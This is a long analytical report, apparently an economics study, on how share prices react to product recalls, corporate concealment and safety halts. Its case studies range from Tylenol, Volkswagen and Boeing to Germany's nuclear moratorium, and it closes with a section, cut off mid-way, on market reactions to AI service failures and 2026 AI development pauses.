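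Mukherjee told the University of Illinois that "the waiting game doesn't ultimately work". The device data support this for companies that waited and then announced a recall, but they don't include companies that waited and never announced one. Wowak, a co-author of the clustering study, has proposed requiring carmakers to report when they first knew of a defect. This would let researchers measure delay in car recalls more accurately, but it would still miss companies that never announced a recall, because a company only reports the date once it has decided to recall the product.

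## Case histories of prompt action and of concealment

Managers and business students mostly learn what recalls and safety halts cost from a few famous cases, usually by contrasting Johnson & Johnson with Volkswagen. In those two cases, one at General Motors, and later ones at Boeing and the driverless-car company Cruise, the size of the loss depended more on how much of the business was at risk than on how soon the company admitted the problem. Johnson & Johnson recalled its painkiller Tylenol within days of a poisoning, while Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, but both lost a large part of their market value. General Motors left a deadly fault unreported for a decade and lost little.

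### Tylenol, 1982

Seven people died in Chicago in 1982 after taking Tylenol capsules laced with cyanide. A newspaper reporter telephoned Johnson & Johnson about three of the deaths on the morning of 30 September. According to Moore (1982), in *The fight to save Tylenol*, the company learned early the next day that the poisoned capsules came from two different factories, so the tampering must have happened in Chicago. By Monday 4 October the chairman, James Burke, wanted to recall Extra-Strength capsules nationwide. The FBI objected that a recall would show the poisoner he could bring a large company to its knees, and the FDA feared it would cause more alarm than it relieved. After an apparent copycat poisoning on Tuesday, the FDA agreed, and the company recalled 31 million bottles.

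The recall was fast, but it would count as passive in most studies that compare proactive with passive recalls, because it followed reported deaths.

Johnson & Johnson's shares closed at $46.13 the night before news of the Tylenol deaths and fell by seven dollars, or 15%, within a few days. Tylenol had supplied an estimated 15–20% of the company's profits, so investors were valuing the shares roughly as if the brand were finished. Customers stayed away out of fear. In a company survey, 61% of Tylenol users said they were unlikely to buy the capsules again, although 87% said the maker was not responsible for the deaths.

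By 11 November the shares stood at $47.13, and Burke told reporters that stockholders had remained loyal (Behof, 1982). But the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had risen by about 16% over the same six weeks. Measured against the index, Johnson & Johnson's shareholders were still about 14% worse off, a loss of about $1.1 billion on a company worth $8 billion. Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain (1992), in *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices*, put the loss at 29%, or $2.31 billion. Such a wide gap between estimates is unsurprising for a single company during a rally, when the result depends heavily on the dates and benchmark chosen.

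By either measure, shareholders lost far more than the direct costs. Burke put the cost of the recall at $100 million before tax, and Time's *A Hard Decision to Swallow* gives an estimate of $300 million for the recall and relaunch together. Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, also found losses well beyond the direct costs and attributed the excess to brand damage. Some of that excess may have been the expected cost of winning customers back. Maloney (1999), in *Brand Names*, a set of lecture notes, reports that a year of advertising to restore Tylenol cost about as much as shareholders had lost. That report is hard to reconcile with the $300 million estimate, since even the smaller measure of shareholders' loss is more than three times that amount.

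Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 7% after the poisonings and recovered to nearly 29% within a year, according to Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983). But Johnson & Johnson's profits, which had grown by 16.9% a year between 1976 and 1982, grew by only 4.5% in 1983 and fell by 6% in 1984, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Tylenol fatality case finds Johnson & Johnson better able to regain stride*. By early February 1986 the company's shares had gained 16% since the eve of the poisonings, while the S&P 500 had gained about 75%. An analyst quoted in the article also blamed unprofitable divisions unrelated to Tylenol, so the poisonings can't account for the whole shortfall.

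That month a woman in New York died after taking poisoned Tylenol. The company again reacted within a day, but its shares fell $5.50, or 10%, in a week, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*. The company then stopped selling all non-prescription drugs in capsules. Together, that decision and the recall cost it $85 million after tax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Scare Cited as J&J Reports Loss*. Mitchell found no significant loss after poisonings of other painkillers, whose makers had less valuable brands.

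Neither year's share price shows what Johnson & Johnson gained by acting quickly. Investors were reacting mainly to the poisonings, and nobody knows how far the shares would have fallen if Burke had followed the FBI's advice.

Dowdell and colleagues also found that 28 other drug companies lost an average of $310 million each, or $8.68 billion in total. These losses came while regulators were drafting rules on tamper-resistant packaging, not at the time of the poisonings. But the packaging can't have cost that much. Johnson & Johnson estimated its own cost at 2.4 cents a package. At an interest rate of 10%, $8.68 billion would provide $868 million a year forever, enough to seal 36 billion packages a year, or more than 150 for every American. Investors may have feared wider regulation, or drug shares may have trailed the rally for reasons unrelated to Tylenol.

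### Volkswagen, 2015

From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2017) describes how this came to light. In May 2014 researchers at West Virginia University found that the cars polluted far more on the road than in tests. Volkswagen responded that December with a voluntary recall, but the cars failed again when California's regulator retested them in May 2015. In July the regulators threatened to withhold approval of the 2016 models. Volkswagen confessed to them on 3 September, and the US Environmental Protection Agency made the matter public on 18 September. A study that classified recalls by who started them could have counted the December 2014 recall in the company's favour.

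Volkswagen's shares fell by 33% in two trading days, cutting the company's value by about €25 billion. At the end of August 2016 they were still 24% below their earlier price, and they had not fully recovered by September 2018. *Volkswagen Confirms Its Biggest Annual Loss Ever After $18 Billion Hit* (Smith, 2016) reports that the company set aside €16.2 billion in its 2015 accounts, made the largest annual loss in its history and cut its dividend to a few cents. *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) puts the total cost at more than €30 billion, and Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025* records another €0.1 billion for that year.

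Volkswagen's direct costs therefore exceeded the initial fall in its market value. Fines, buybacks and lawsuits probably explain most of that fall, with any loss of trust too small to separate from them. The residual method would imply no reputational harm at all, but that result is unreliable because Volkswagen paid the costs over a decade, which lowers their present value, and investors in September 2015 could only guess at their size.

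Other German carmakers also lost sales. Bachmann and colleagues compared BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart with non-German makes in the United States and found that their sales growth dropped by about nine percentage points after the scandal. A model of what car buyers want gave a similar picture and let the researchers divide the change in 2016 sales into parts:

| Cause | Vehicles | Value ($ billion) |
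|---|---|---|
| Buyers leaving Volkswagen | +398,032 | +22.0 |
| Buyers leaving diesel | −30,609 | −0.7 |
| Buyers avoiding German makes | −472,084 | −26.5 |
| Total | −104,661 | −5.2 |

The model's total is more believable than its parts. In the model, almost 400,000 extra buyers choose BMW, Mercedes-Benz or Smart instead of a Volkswagen, but the Volkswagen group sold only about 600,000 vehicles a year in the country. If the model exaggerates that switch, it must also exaggerate the damage to German makes by a similar amount, and the two errors would roughly offset each other in the total. In the journal version, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) still put that damage at 34.6% of the other German makers' annual sales.

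Shares in BMW had an abnormal fall of 7.2% between 16 and 22 September 2015, and shares in Daimler, which owned Mercedes-Benz and Smart, had one of 11.4%. Bachmann and colleagues take this as further evidence that German carmakers share a reputation. They argue that American buyers had no reason to think the other German carmakers had cheated, and they found no surge in internet searches about those companies. Investors may have been more suspicious than car buyers. In 2020 Daimler agreed to pay about $2.2 billion to settle American claims that it had also cheated on diesel emissions, so its shares may have fallen in 2015 partly because investors correctly guessed that it had.

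Company accounts don't include the harm to people who breathed the extra pollution. One estimate cited by Bachmann and colleagues values the years of healthy life they lost at $39 billion, more than Volkswagen has paid.

### General Motors' ignition switch, 2014

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Engineers knew by 2002 that the switch was weaker than specified, and in 2005 the company rejected a fix as too expensive. An inquiry that General Motors commissioned from Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, found that staff had classed the stalling as an inconvenience to customers because they did not realise it also switched off the airbags. In a later settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that it had understood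 the danger by the spring of 2012 and kept it from the regulator until February 2014.

General Motors' share price barely moved after the first recall, on 13 February 2014. The worst day came on 11 March, when reports of congressional and criminal investigations took about 5%, or $3 billion, off the company's value. By the end of March the recall covered 2.6 million cars. The company paid $900 million to settle the criminal case, nearly $600 million through a fund that accepted claims for 124 deaths, and $575 million to settle lawsuits by shareholders and injured people. At the end of 2016 the shares were worth about $35, roughly what they had been before the recall, although the S&P 500 had risen by more than a fifth.

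The ten-year delay cost General Motors so little partly because few future sales depended on the defective cars. It had stopped making the Cobalt in 2010, and two of the brands involved, Saturn and Pontiac, no longer existed. The company's American sales rose in 2014, even though it recalled some 30 million vehicles worldwide that year for various faults.

Many of the shareholders who paid for General Motors' delay had not owned its shares when the delay began. The company went bankrupt in 2009, and people who had held its shares in 2005 lost almost everything. The costs of the defect then fell on those who bought shares in the new company. This weakens any claim that the market punishes concealment, since the losses may fall on people who had no say in it and could not have known about it.

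### Boeing's 737 MAX, 2018–19

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor had led a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and in a 2021 settlement it admitted that two of its pilots had misled the US aviation regulator about the program. After the crash Boeing sent airlines instructions for handling the fault and started to rewrite the software, but the planes kept flying. In December 2018 the regulator's analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 and killed 157 people.

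Boeing's shares fell by nearly 7% on the day of the first crash, then climbed to a record of $440.62 on 1 March 2019, nine days before the second crash. A director judging by the share price at that point would have thought the decision to keep flying was a success. After the second crash, the shares lost 11%, or about $27 billion, in two days as one country after another grounded the plane.

Those two days accounted for only about half of the fall. US regulators grounded the plane for twenty months, and Boeing's shares fell further as its return was delayed. They dropped another 7% on 18 October 2019, after the release of messages from 2016 in which a Boeing pilot described problems with MCAS. By the end of the year they were 23% below their level before the second crash, a loss of about $54 billion. In January 2020 Boeing put the direct cost at $18.6 billion, mostly from compensation to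 airlines and disrupted production. The pandemic then sharply reduced air travel, so later share prices are a poor measure of the crashes' effect.

Grounding the plane in November 2018 might not have saved shareholders much of this, because regulators might have found the same faults and kept it on the ground just as long. But it would have prevented the second crash, which killed 157 people, and the lawsuits that followed.

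### Cruise, 2023

General Motors also owned most of Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. By the next morning more than a hundred Cruise employees knew about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that staff had meant to play the whole video but had connection trouble, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly for misrepresenting the safety of its cars.

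General Motors' shares fell by about 2% that day, but it is almost impossible to tell how much of the fall was due to Cruise, because GM had also reported its quarterly results that morning and withdrawn its profit forecast over a strike. Cruise had no listed shares of its own, but an outside valuation of the shares it gave employees fell from $24.27 to $11.80 in one quarter.

Cruise paid about $2 million in regulatory fines and penalties, but losing its permission to operate did far more damage. It stopped driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed 900 people, about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 its parent, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion. GM's shares had by then risen by around 80% since the suspension. Cruise had been losing about $2 billion a year, so ending the business saved GM's shareholders money.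 Cruise employees lost jobs, and their Cruise shares lost half their value.

### Speed, size and the share price

| Case | Time from knowledge to recall or disclosure | Shares at the main disclosure | Shares later | S&P 500 over the same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol | 5 days | −15% in a few days | +16% after 40 months | About +75% |
| Volkswagen | 16 months after outside tests | −33% in two days | −24% after 11 months | About +10% |
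| GM ignition switch | About a decade | −5% on the worst day | Unchanged after 34 months | About +23% |
| Boeing | 19 weeks between crashes | −11% in two days | −23% after 10 months | About +18% |
| Cruise (GM's shares) | 3 weeks | −2%, with other news | About +80% after 14 months | About +39% |

The company that acted fastest had the second-largest initial fall in share price, and the one that waited longest had one of the smallest. Merck lost about 27% of its value in one day in September 2004 when it chose to withdraw Vioxx, a painkiller with sales of $2.5 billion a year. These falls make more sense as investors' estimates of what each company stood to lose. Tylenol and Vioxx were leading products and Volkswagen faced a bill that could have bankrupted a smaller company, whereas the Cobalt was a cheap car no longer in production.

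This is consistent with the regression evidence that delay is expensive when a defect is serious, because the regressions compare companies with similar defects and these five had almost nothing in common.

### Would the expected loss deter a manager?

Bromiley and Marcus asked whether losses on the stock market would stop a manager who was willing to sell a defective car. They used a simple model:

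expected gain = extra income from the defective car − probability of a recall × cost of the recall

Selling the defective car breaks even when the probability of a recall equals the income divided by the cost, and it is profitable when the probability is lower.

One analysis examined the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision and which Ford recalled in 1978. It assumed sales of 1.5 million cars and used 1981 dollars. By its estimates, Ford saved $16.5–34.5 million by leaving the tank unchanged and earned another $12.4–20.1 million by launching the car five to eight months sooner. Lawsuits over deaths and injuries cost the company $23.6–33.6 million, so without a recall it would have come out $5.3–21.0 million ahead.

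They based the cost of a recall on the average two-day share-price fall in their sample, 0.64%, or $27 million for a company of Ford's size. At that cost, the break-even probability is 20% on the low estimate of income and almost 80% on the high one. With the larger losses of 1977–78, when the regulator was strictest, it falls to between 9% and 34%. Over a 21-day window, which includes the rebound in share prices, the manager profits on the high estimate even if a recall is certain.

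Bromiley and Marcus thought the real probability was likely below 10%. Between 1981 and 1987 the regulator asked carmakers for 29 recalls, and only seven of those requests led to any recall. At 10%, selling the defective car was profitable in 13 of the 14 combinations of income and market loss that Bromiley and Marcus tried.

The calculation probably understates the deterrent, because it applies the loss from an average recall to an enormous one. Their sample included Ford recalls of as few as 20,000 cars. They estimated the direct cost of the Pinto recall alone at $34–151 million, and investors who understood that cost should have lowered Ford's market value by more than $27 million.

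They also found that direct costs deter a manager once the probability of a recall exceeds 14–16%. The range is narrow only because they paired low income with low costs and high income with high costs. Low income with high costs gives a break-even probability of 4%, and high income with low costs gives 62%.

A heavy penalty does not deter people who don't know that their product is dangerous, as the General Motors ignition switch shows. According to a 2005 internal document released by congressional investigators, a better part would have cost the company about 90 cents a car, or $2.3 million for the 2.6 million cars it eventually recalled. The fines and compensation came to about $2 billion. On those figures, a manager who knew the stakes should have paid for the part even if the chance of exposure was only one in 500. The engineers never made that calculation because they thought the defect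 was only an inconvenience.

### Cases that nobody hears about

People tell the Tylenol story because the brand recovered and the Volkswagen story because the fraud was so large. Choosing cases this way can create a false difference between prompt action and concealment. Suppose prompt and concealed recalls both cost companies 2% of their value on average, with a standard deviation of 5%. The best outcome from 50 prompt recalls would typically be a gain of about 9%, and the worst from 50 concealed ones a loss of about 13%. Students who saw only those two cases in a textbook would attribute the 22-point gap to honesty, even though the average loss is the same for both groups.

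Case histories, like the recall data, leave out the concealments that worked. Accounting fraud offers a rare way to estimate how many there are. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the extra fraud that came to light at these companies to estimate that only about one fraud in three is detected. Disclosure became the cheaper choice for the kettle maker only when the chance of exposure exceeded two-thirds, well above this detection rate.

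Defects that injure people may be harder to hide than false accounts, because victims sue and accident investigators look for patterns. The ignition switch defect became public largely because a lawyer for the family of a woman killed in a Cobalt hired an engineer, who compared old and new switches and found that General Motors had quietly changed the part. Pollution doesn't produce this kind of evidence, since nobody with a damaged lung can tell which car was responsible. Cars with Volkswagen's software had been on American roads for about five years before the West Virginia researchers measured their emissions.

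## Suspended drug trials, grounded aircraft and closed reactors

A company that recalls a product has to repair, replace or refund what it has already sold, whereas a company that suspends a drug trial has usually not sold any of the drug. Its shareholders have to wait longer for the income they expected from the drug, and may lose all of it. Grounded aircraft and closed reactors are already in use, but most of the loss is still future income rather than the cost of repairs. These halts are therefore a better guide than most recalls to the cost of pausing development.

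If a halt surprises investors and affects only one product, the loss is roughly:

fall in company value = s × [q + (1 − q) × d]

Here *s* is the share of the company's value that depends on the product, *q* is the probability that the product never returns, and *d* is the fraction of its value that a temporary halt would destroy.

Suppose a small drug company has 90% of its value in one experimental drug, and a regulator suspends the trial. Investors see a 20% chance that the trial will never resume. If it resumes, the drug will reach the market a year late and lose a tenth of its value, because the patent still expires on the same date. The company's value should fall by 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 25%. A large company with 2% of its value in the same drug would lose about 0.6%.

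If the regulator later lets the trial resume, the small company's shares should rise by about 22%, leaving them still 9% below where they started. If the drug's development ends, they should fall by a further 87%. A researcher who studied only the trials that resumed would see large gains and miss the companies that lost nearly all their value.

### Drug trials on hold

The FDA can impose a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends a trial until the company resolves the agency's concerns. A partial hold restricts only some of the work, such as the use of higher doses.

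Event studies of drug trials have concentrated on results rather than holds. *The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes* (Singh, Rocafort and colleagues, 2022), one of the largest, covers result announcements for 13,807 trials between 2000 and 2020. *Stock Market Returns and Clinical Trial Results of Investigational Compounds* (Hwang, 2013) covers 24 experimental drugs at large American-listed companies between January 2011 and May 2013. Eight had negative results, with a median loss of 1.7% by the day after the announcement.

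A hold should usually cost a company less than a failed trial of the same drug, because a hold may be temporary and a failure often ends the drug's prospects. If Hwang's eight drugs were typical, a hold on one drug would usually cost a large company less than 2% of its value. But eight is a small sample, and a large company can depend heavily on a single drug.

Small companies can lose far more. In January 2015, shares in the biotechnology company Arrowhead Research fell 28% after it disclosed a partial hold on a trial of its hepatitis B drug, according to Citeline's *Arrowhead plummets on FDA partial hold*. That fall was about sixteen times the typical fall after an outright failure in Hwang's sample.

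The fall alone doesn't show how likely investors thought it was that the drug would be abandoned. If 90% of Arrowhead's value depended on the drug and a temporary hold would destroy a tenth of the drug's value, a 28% fall implies that investors saw a 23% chance of abandonment. If only half of the company's value depended on the drug, the same fall implies a chance of about 51%. Arrowhead is also an extreme example, because a hold that barely moves the share price is unlikely to make the news.

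### The DC-10 in 1979

On 25 May 1979 an engine broke off an American Airlines DC-10 as it took off from Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. On 6 June the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew the DC-10's certificate, which grounded the model for 37 days. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reported that 138 planes were grounded in the United States and 132 elsewhere, and that airlines were losing about $5 million a day. At that rate, 37 days would have cost them about $185 million.

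The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value, or $100 million, in the four days after the crash. It lost another 10% when the FAA grounded the plane. In *Fear of Flying?*, a review of research on airline safety, Rose (1991) judges that these losses were much larger than any direct costs of the accident.

Researchers disagree about how much of the loss lasted. According to Rose, Chalk (1986) found that the company was still down 14% to 22% on various dates in July, all statistically significant. Karels (1989) tried to reproduce this and found anything from a 1% gain to a 21% loss, none of it significant. Part of the initial loss reversed when evidence pointed to poor maintenance rather than the plane's design, so the estimate depends on the end date the researcher chooses.

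The estimates are also imprecise, as they are for any single company. If McDonnell Douglas's daily share returns had a standard deviation of 2%, even a true loss of 20% over 30 trading days would fall just short of statistical significance.

The company's later sales suggest that investors were right to worry. After the crash, Alitalia cancelled an order for six DC-10s and American Airlines cancelled options on three, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. McDonnell Douglas delivered 41 of the planes in 1980, 25 in 1981 and 11 in 1982. Its president told shareholders that it had lost at least some sales because of the crash and its aftermath. The grounding can't account for the whole decline, though, because two more DC-10s had fatal accidents in late 1979, both attributed to human error.

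Few of the lost orders seem to have resulted from passengers avoiding the DC-10. Barnett and Lofaso (1983), whose work Rose summarises, compared the plane's share of traffic on 18 routes in the six months before and after the crash and found no systematic change. But they had no data on fares, so airlines might have kept passengers by charging less.

Airlines that flew the DC-10 lost less than its maker. Karels found that the grounding announcement took 5.3% off American Airlines' shares and 2.9% off those of other airlines with DC-10s. Airlines without any were unaffected. Mansur, Cochran and Froio (1989), in *The Relationship Between the Equity Return Levels of Airline Companies*, similarly found that investors distinguished between airlines by how many DC-10s they had.

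An airline could expect to fly its DC-10s again or replace them with other planes. If DC-10s carried a fifth of its passengers, a 37-day grounding would affect about 2% of a year's traffic. McDonnell Douglas, the DC-10's manufacturer, risked losing sales for years. Airlines without DC-10s could carry stranded passengers, but a few weeks of extra traffic would add little to the value of a company that investors expect to operate for decades.

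### The crash or the grounding?

Another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in July 1989, and this time the FAA did not ground the model. Early reports blamed the design of the plane's hydraulic system, yet McDonnell Douglas's shares fell by only 0.9% the next day, against 0.7% for the market. But on 14 routes, about one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it in the first two weeks. By the eighth week, bookings had returned to within 10% of their earlier level.

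Rose suggests that investors in 1979 may have been reacting more to the FAA's intervention than to a loss of reputation. The agency could have required expensive changes to every DC-10 before allowing the planes to fly or the company to sell more. The Sioux City crash fits that explanation, but it could also be explained by McDonnell Douglas having few future DC-10 sales to lose, since it was ending production by 1989. Half of the 1979 share-price loss came before the grounding, which counts against Rose's explanation unless investors already feared a grounding.

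Other crashes provide only weak evidence that accidents generally lower manufacturers' share prices. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, put the average loss at $21.3 million when the soundness of the aircraft was in question, and concluded that regulation and lawsuits did not explain all of it. Rose points out that the 1979 crash may have inflated this average. A single loss of $100 million would make up about a quarter of the total for the 19 accidents studied. Accidents involving Boeing and Lockheed planes had no significant effect on those companies' shares.

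The cause of a crash may matter more to share prices than the crash itself. The thesis *Market forces and aircraft safety* examined three fatal accidents and found that the effect on share prices varied with the primary cause. Chance and Ferris (1987), cited by Rose, studied 46 accidents without sorting them by cause and found no effect on manufacturers.

### When regulators lift a grounding

The grounding of the Boeing 787 is a clearer case of a halt without a disaster. After an electrical fire, a fuel leak and other faults in early January 2013, the FAA grounded the plane on 16 January and Boeing suspended deliveries. The FAA approved a redesigned battery on 19 April.

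Boeing's shares had an abnormal fall of 3.2% on the day the 787 was grounded, according to *The 787 Dreamliner* (Schwartz and Busby, 2014). *The Effect on Stockholder's Wealth on Critical Systems Failure and Remedy* (Gokhale, Raghavan and Tremblay, 2014) found a cumulative loss of almost 4% over four trading days and a gain of almost 2% when the FAA approved the new design.

Most of the recovery happened before the approval. Schwartz and Busby found that Boeing's cumulative abnormal return began to improve in mid-February, while the company was working on the battery, and was positive by March. Investors had probably priced in most of the approval before it came, so that day's gain understates the recovery.

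The initial 4% fall was small given how important the plane was to Boeing. The company was worth just under $60 billion, so it lost about $2.3 billion in value. Schwartz and Busby estimate that each additional 100 planes sold would be worth $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion. By that estimate, investors reacted as if Boeing had lost 100 to 150 of the 3,500 sales it expected over twenty years.

That estimate probably understates the sales investors expected Boeing to lose. It puts the present value of the 787's future cash flows at up to $80 billion, more than investors thought the whole company was worth. If each plane was worth less, the same fall in the share price would represent more lost sales. Even so, investors evidently expected most airlines to wait for the plane. Investors fared worse with the 737 MAX, which was grounded for twenty months.

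Schwartz and Busby found no significant abnormal return for Airbus's parent company, EADS, when the FAA grounded the Boeing 787. Airlines order planes years in advance, so a fault that Boeing could fix within months gave them little reason to switch to Airbus.

### Germany's nuclear moratorium

Governments sometimes order safety halts across an industry. An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan on Friday 11 March 2011. The following Monday, the German government announced that it would close the country's oldest reactors immediately and suspend its plan to extend reactors' lives for three months. Seven of the 17 reactors had to shut for safety checks, although none of them had had an accident. The decision was a surprise because the same government had extended reactors' lives by an average of 12 years only three months earlier.

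*How Policy Changes Affect Shareholder Wealth* (Betzer, Doumet and Rinne, 2011) measured the effect on E.ON, RWE and EnBW, the three listed German companies that operated reactors. Their average abnormal return was −3.27% on the Monday and −3.50% over 20 trading days. The 20-day loss was statistically significant in only some of the tests.

Investors appear to have expected the closures to last longer than three months. RWE later sued the state of Hesse for about €230 million over the moratorium's effect on two reactors, according to NERA, an economics consultancy that worked for Hesse. If the other closed reactors had lost as much, the moratorium would have cost the three companies about €0.8 billion, but their abnormal loss on the Monday was roughly €2.7 billion. Parliament voted in June to close all the country's reactors by 2022.

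Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012), in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy*, found a larger five-day loss of 6.4%, significant only at the 10% level. They left out EnBW because investors could trade only about 1% of its shares. If EnBW's price had not moved, including it would have reduced the average loss to 4.3%. That is almost exactly the five-day loss in Betzer and colleagues' data, so the two studies' results for E.ON and RWE are largely consistent.

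The moratorium's effect is harder to separate from the disaster's. In their journal version, Betzer, Doumet and Rinne (2013) conclude that the policy, not the disaster, moved German share prices. But the government announced the moratorium at 4:05 p.m. on the Monday, late in the trading day, after investors had spent the weekend reading about an explosion and possible meltdowns. Some of that day's loss may have come before the announcement.

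Comparisons with other countries partly support Betzer and colleagues. They found no significant loss at power companies in the United States, which kept its nuclear policy. Swiss companies lost 16% over 20 days after their government stopped plans for three new reactors. But French companies lost 5.6%, and France did not change its policy either. Investors may have feared that it would, or that regulators would demand expensive safety work.

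### Companies that sold substitutes

Betzer and colleagues found that shares in 35 German renewable energy companies rose by an average of 11.1% on the day of the moratorium and 17.9% over 20 days. They concluded that these gains almost cancelled out the nuclear companies' losses, leaving a combined fall in market value of €0.2 billion.

That result depends on the day chosen. Two trading days after the earthquake, the combined loss was €5.5 billion. The totals are also raw changes in market value, so they include general market movements. Applying the 20-day abnormal returns to each group's value before the moratorium gives a loss of about €2.9 billion for nuclear companies and a gain of €1.5 billion for renewable ones. This estimate is rough because the average returns count small and large companies equally, but it suggests that renewable companies gained only about half of what nuclear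 companies lost.

Ferstl and colleagues found an even larger average gain of 39.6% over five days for eight alternative energy companies. Three solar companies accounted for about four-fifths of it, and the median gain was about 22%. Conergy, one of the three, had an abnormal rise of 109% in one day. Another, Systaic, was in insolvency proceedings within three weeks. Over the next four weeks the eight companies lost an average of 16%, though this loss was not statistically significant. Investors may have overestimated how much these companies would benefit.

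Foreign suppliers also stood to gain. Shares in Austrian energy companies, which had no nuclear plants, rose by 15.7% over 20 days. Betzer and colleagues attribute this to expectations of higher electricity prices. E.ON, RWE and EnBW also had coal and gas plants that would earn more if prices rose, so their losses might have been larger if they had run only reactors.

### Why some halts cost more than others

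| Halt | Who lost | Length | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrowhead's drug trial | Developer | Uncertain when announced | 28%, unadjusted for the market |
| DC-10 | Manufacturer | 37 days | About 20% at first |
| DC-10 | Airlines other than American | 37 days | 2.9% on the grounding announcement |
| 787 | Manufacturer | Three months | Almost 4% over four days |
| German reactors | Three operators | Announced as three months, later permanent | 3.5% over 20 days |

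The length of a halt is a poor guide to its cost. The DC-10 was back in service within six weeks, while the 787 was grounded for three months, yet McDonnell Douglas's initial loss was about five times Boeing's. Investors could not know in June 1979 that the grounding would be short. A DC-10 crash had also just killed 273 people and nobody yet knew why, whereas Boeing had a faulty battery that it could redesign. The initial loss depends on how long investors expect the halt to last and whether they think the company can fix the problem.

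A company that depends more on the halted product should lose more, and most of the evidence supports this. Ferstl and colleagues cite research on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, after which power companies more committed to nuclear energy suffered larger losses. The pattern was less clear after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. In one study of American power companies, those with 10–20% of their capacity in nuclear plants did worst. Another study found larger losses at companies with reactors still under construction, so investors may care about more than the amount of nuclear capacity.

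Whether rivals also have to stop matters most when they could otherwise take the company's customers. Suppose the kettle maker expects profits worth $200 million from a new kettle, but finds a possible fire risk and delays the launch by six months. If every rival has to wait too, it loses about $9 million because the money arrives later, at an interest rate of 10% a year. If rivals carry on and take a quarter of its future customers, it loses about $57 million.

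When a safety halt applies to several companies, it protects each of them only from losing customers to the others. Germany closed reactors belonging to all three listed nuclear operators, but their customers could still buy electricity from wind farms or from Austria. Competitors did not gain measurably from either aircraft grounding, probably because airlines cannot replace a fleet in a few weeks. A rival is more likely to gain if it has a substitute ready and customers can switch quickly.

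A company may also be able to sue a government that orders it to stop, as RWE sued Hesse. A company that stops voluntarily has no such claim, even if its reason and lost income are the same.

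## Share prices after AI failures and AI pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work on new models in 2026 without a government order. These pauses are the most direct evidence of how investors react when an AI developer stops for safety reasons, but they provide very little share-price data. OpenAI had no listed shares. Anthropic's had traded for less than two weeks, and they rose 15.9% on a day when several other news events could have moved them. Researchers have more data on failures of AI products, which seem to lower share prices on average, as recalls do, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

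### AI failures at listed companies

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures lowered firm value. Small companies' shares fell more than large companies' shares, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Failures of accuracy cost the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

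The overall loss is better supported than the ranking. If the 120 failures were divided evenly, each type would have 30. With a standard deviation of 4% in the returns, a gap of less than about 2 percentage points between two types would be hard to tell from chance. The ranking is still plausible, because inaccuracy makes a service worse for paying customers, while unfairness may harm job applicants or borrowers who never chose to use it. The British financial penalties showed a similar difference between harm to customers and harm to outsiders.

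Recent failures may cost more because companies now depend more on AI, or because technology shares have swung more widely. The study appeared in November 2024, so it can't show how investors react to the AI agents that caused most of the alarm in 2026.

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, examined five American banks and financial companies and found an average short-term cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −21.04%. This is a far larger loss than the 2% or less found in most large samples of recalls.

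One company can account for most of a five-company average. The five losses add up to about 105 percentage points, so one loss of 90% and four of about 4% would give the same average. With only five observations, *t* also has to exceed 2.78, rather than 1.96, for the average to be significant at the 5% level. If the five losses had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from a loss of 46% to a gain of 4%.

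Durongkadej and colleagues also found that companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than companies without them. They present this as a consequence of the incidents, but financial weakness could instead make incidents more likely. Shares in a struggling bank also swing widely regardless of its software, so a large fall near an AI incident may be due more to the bank's loans than to the incident.

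The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. If financial shares as a group have a daily standard deviation of 1%, the average of five three-day windows has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, six times the measured loss. The study gives researchers a reason to look at more banks, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much an AI failure would cost a bank.

### When the company had already disclosed the risk

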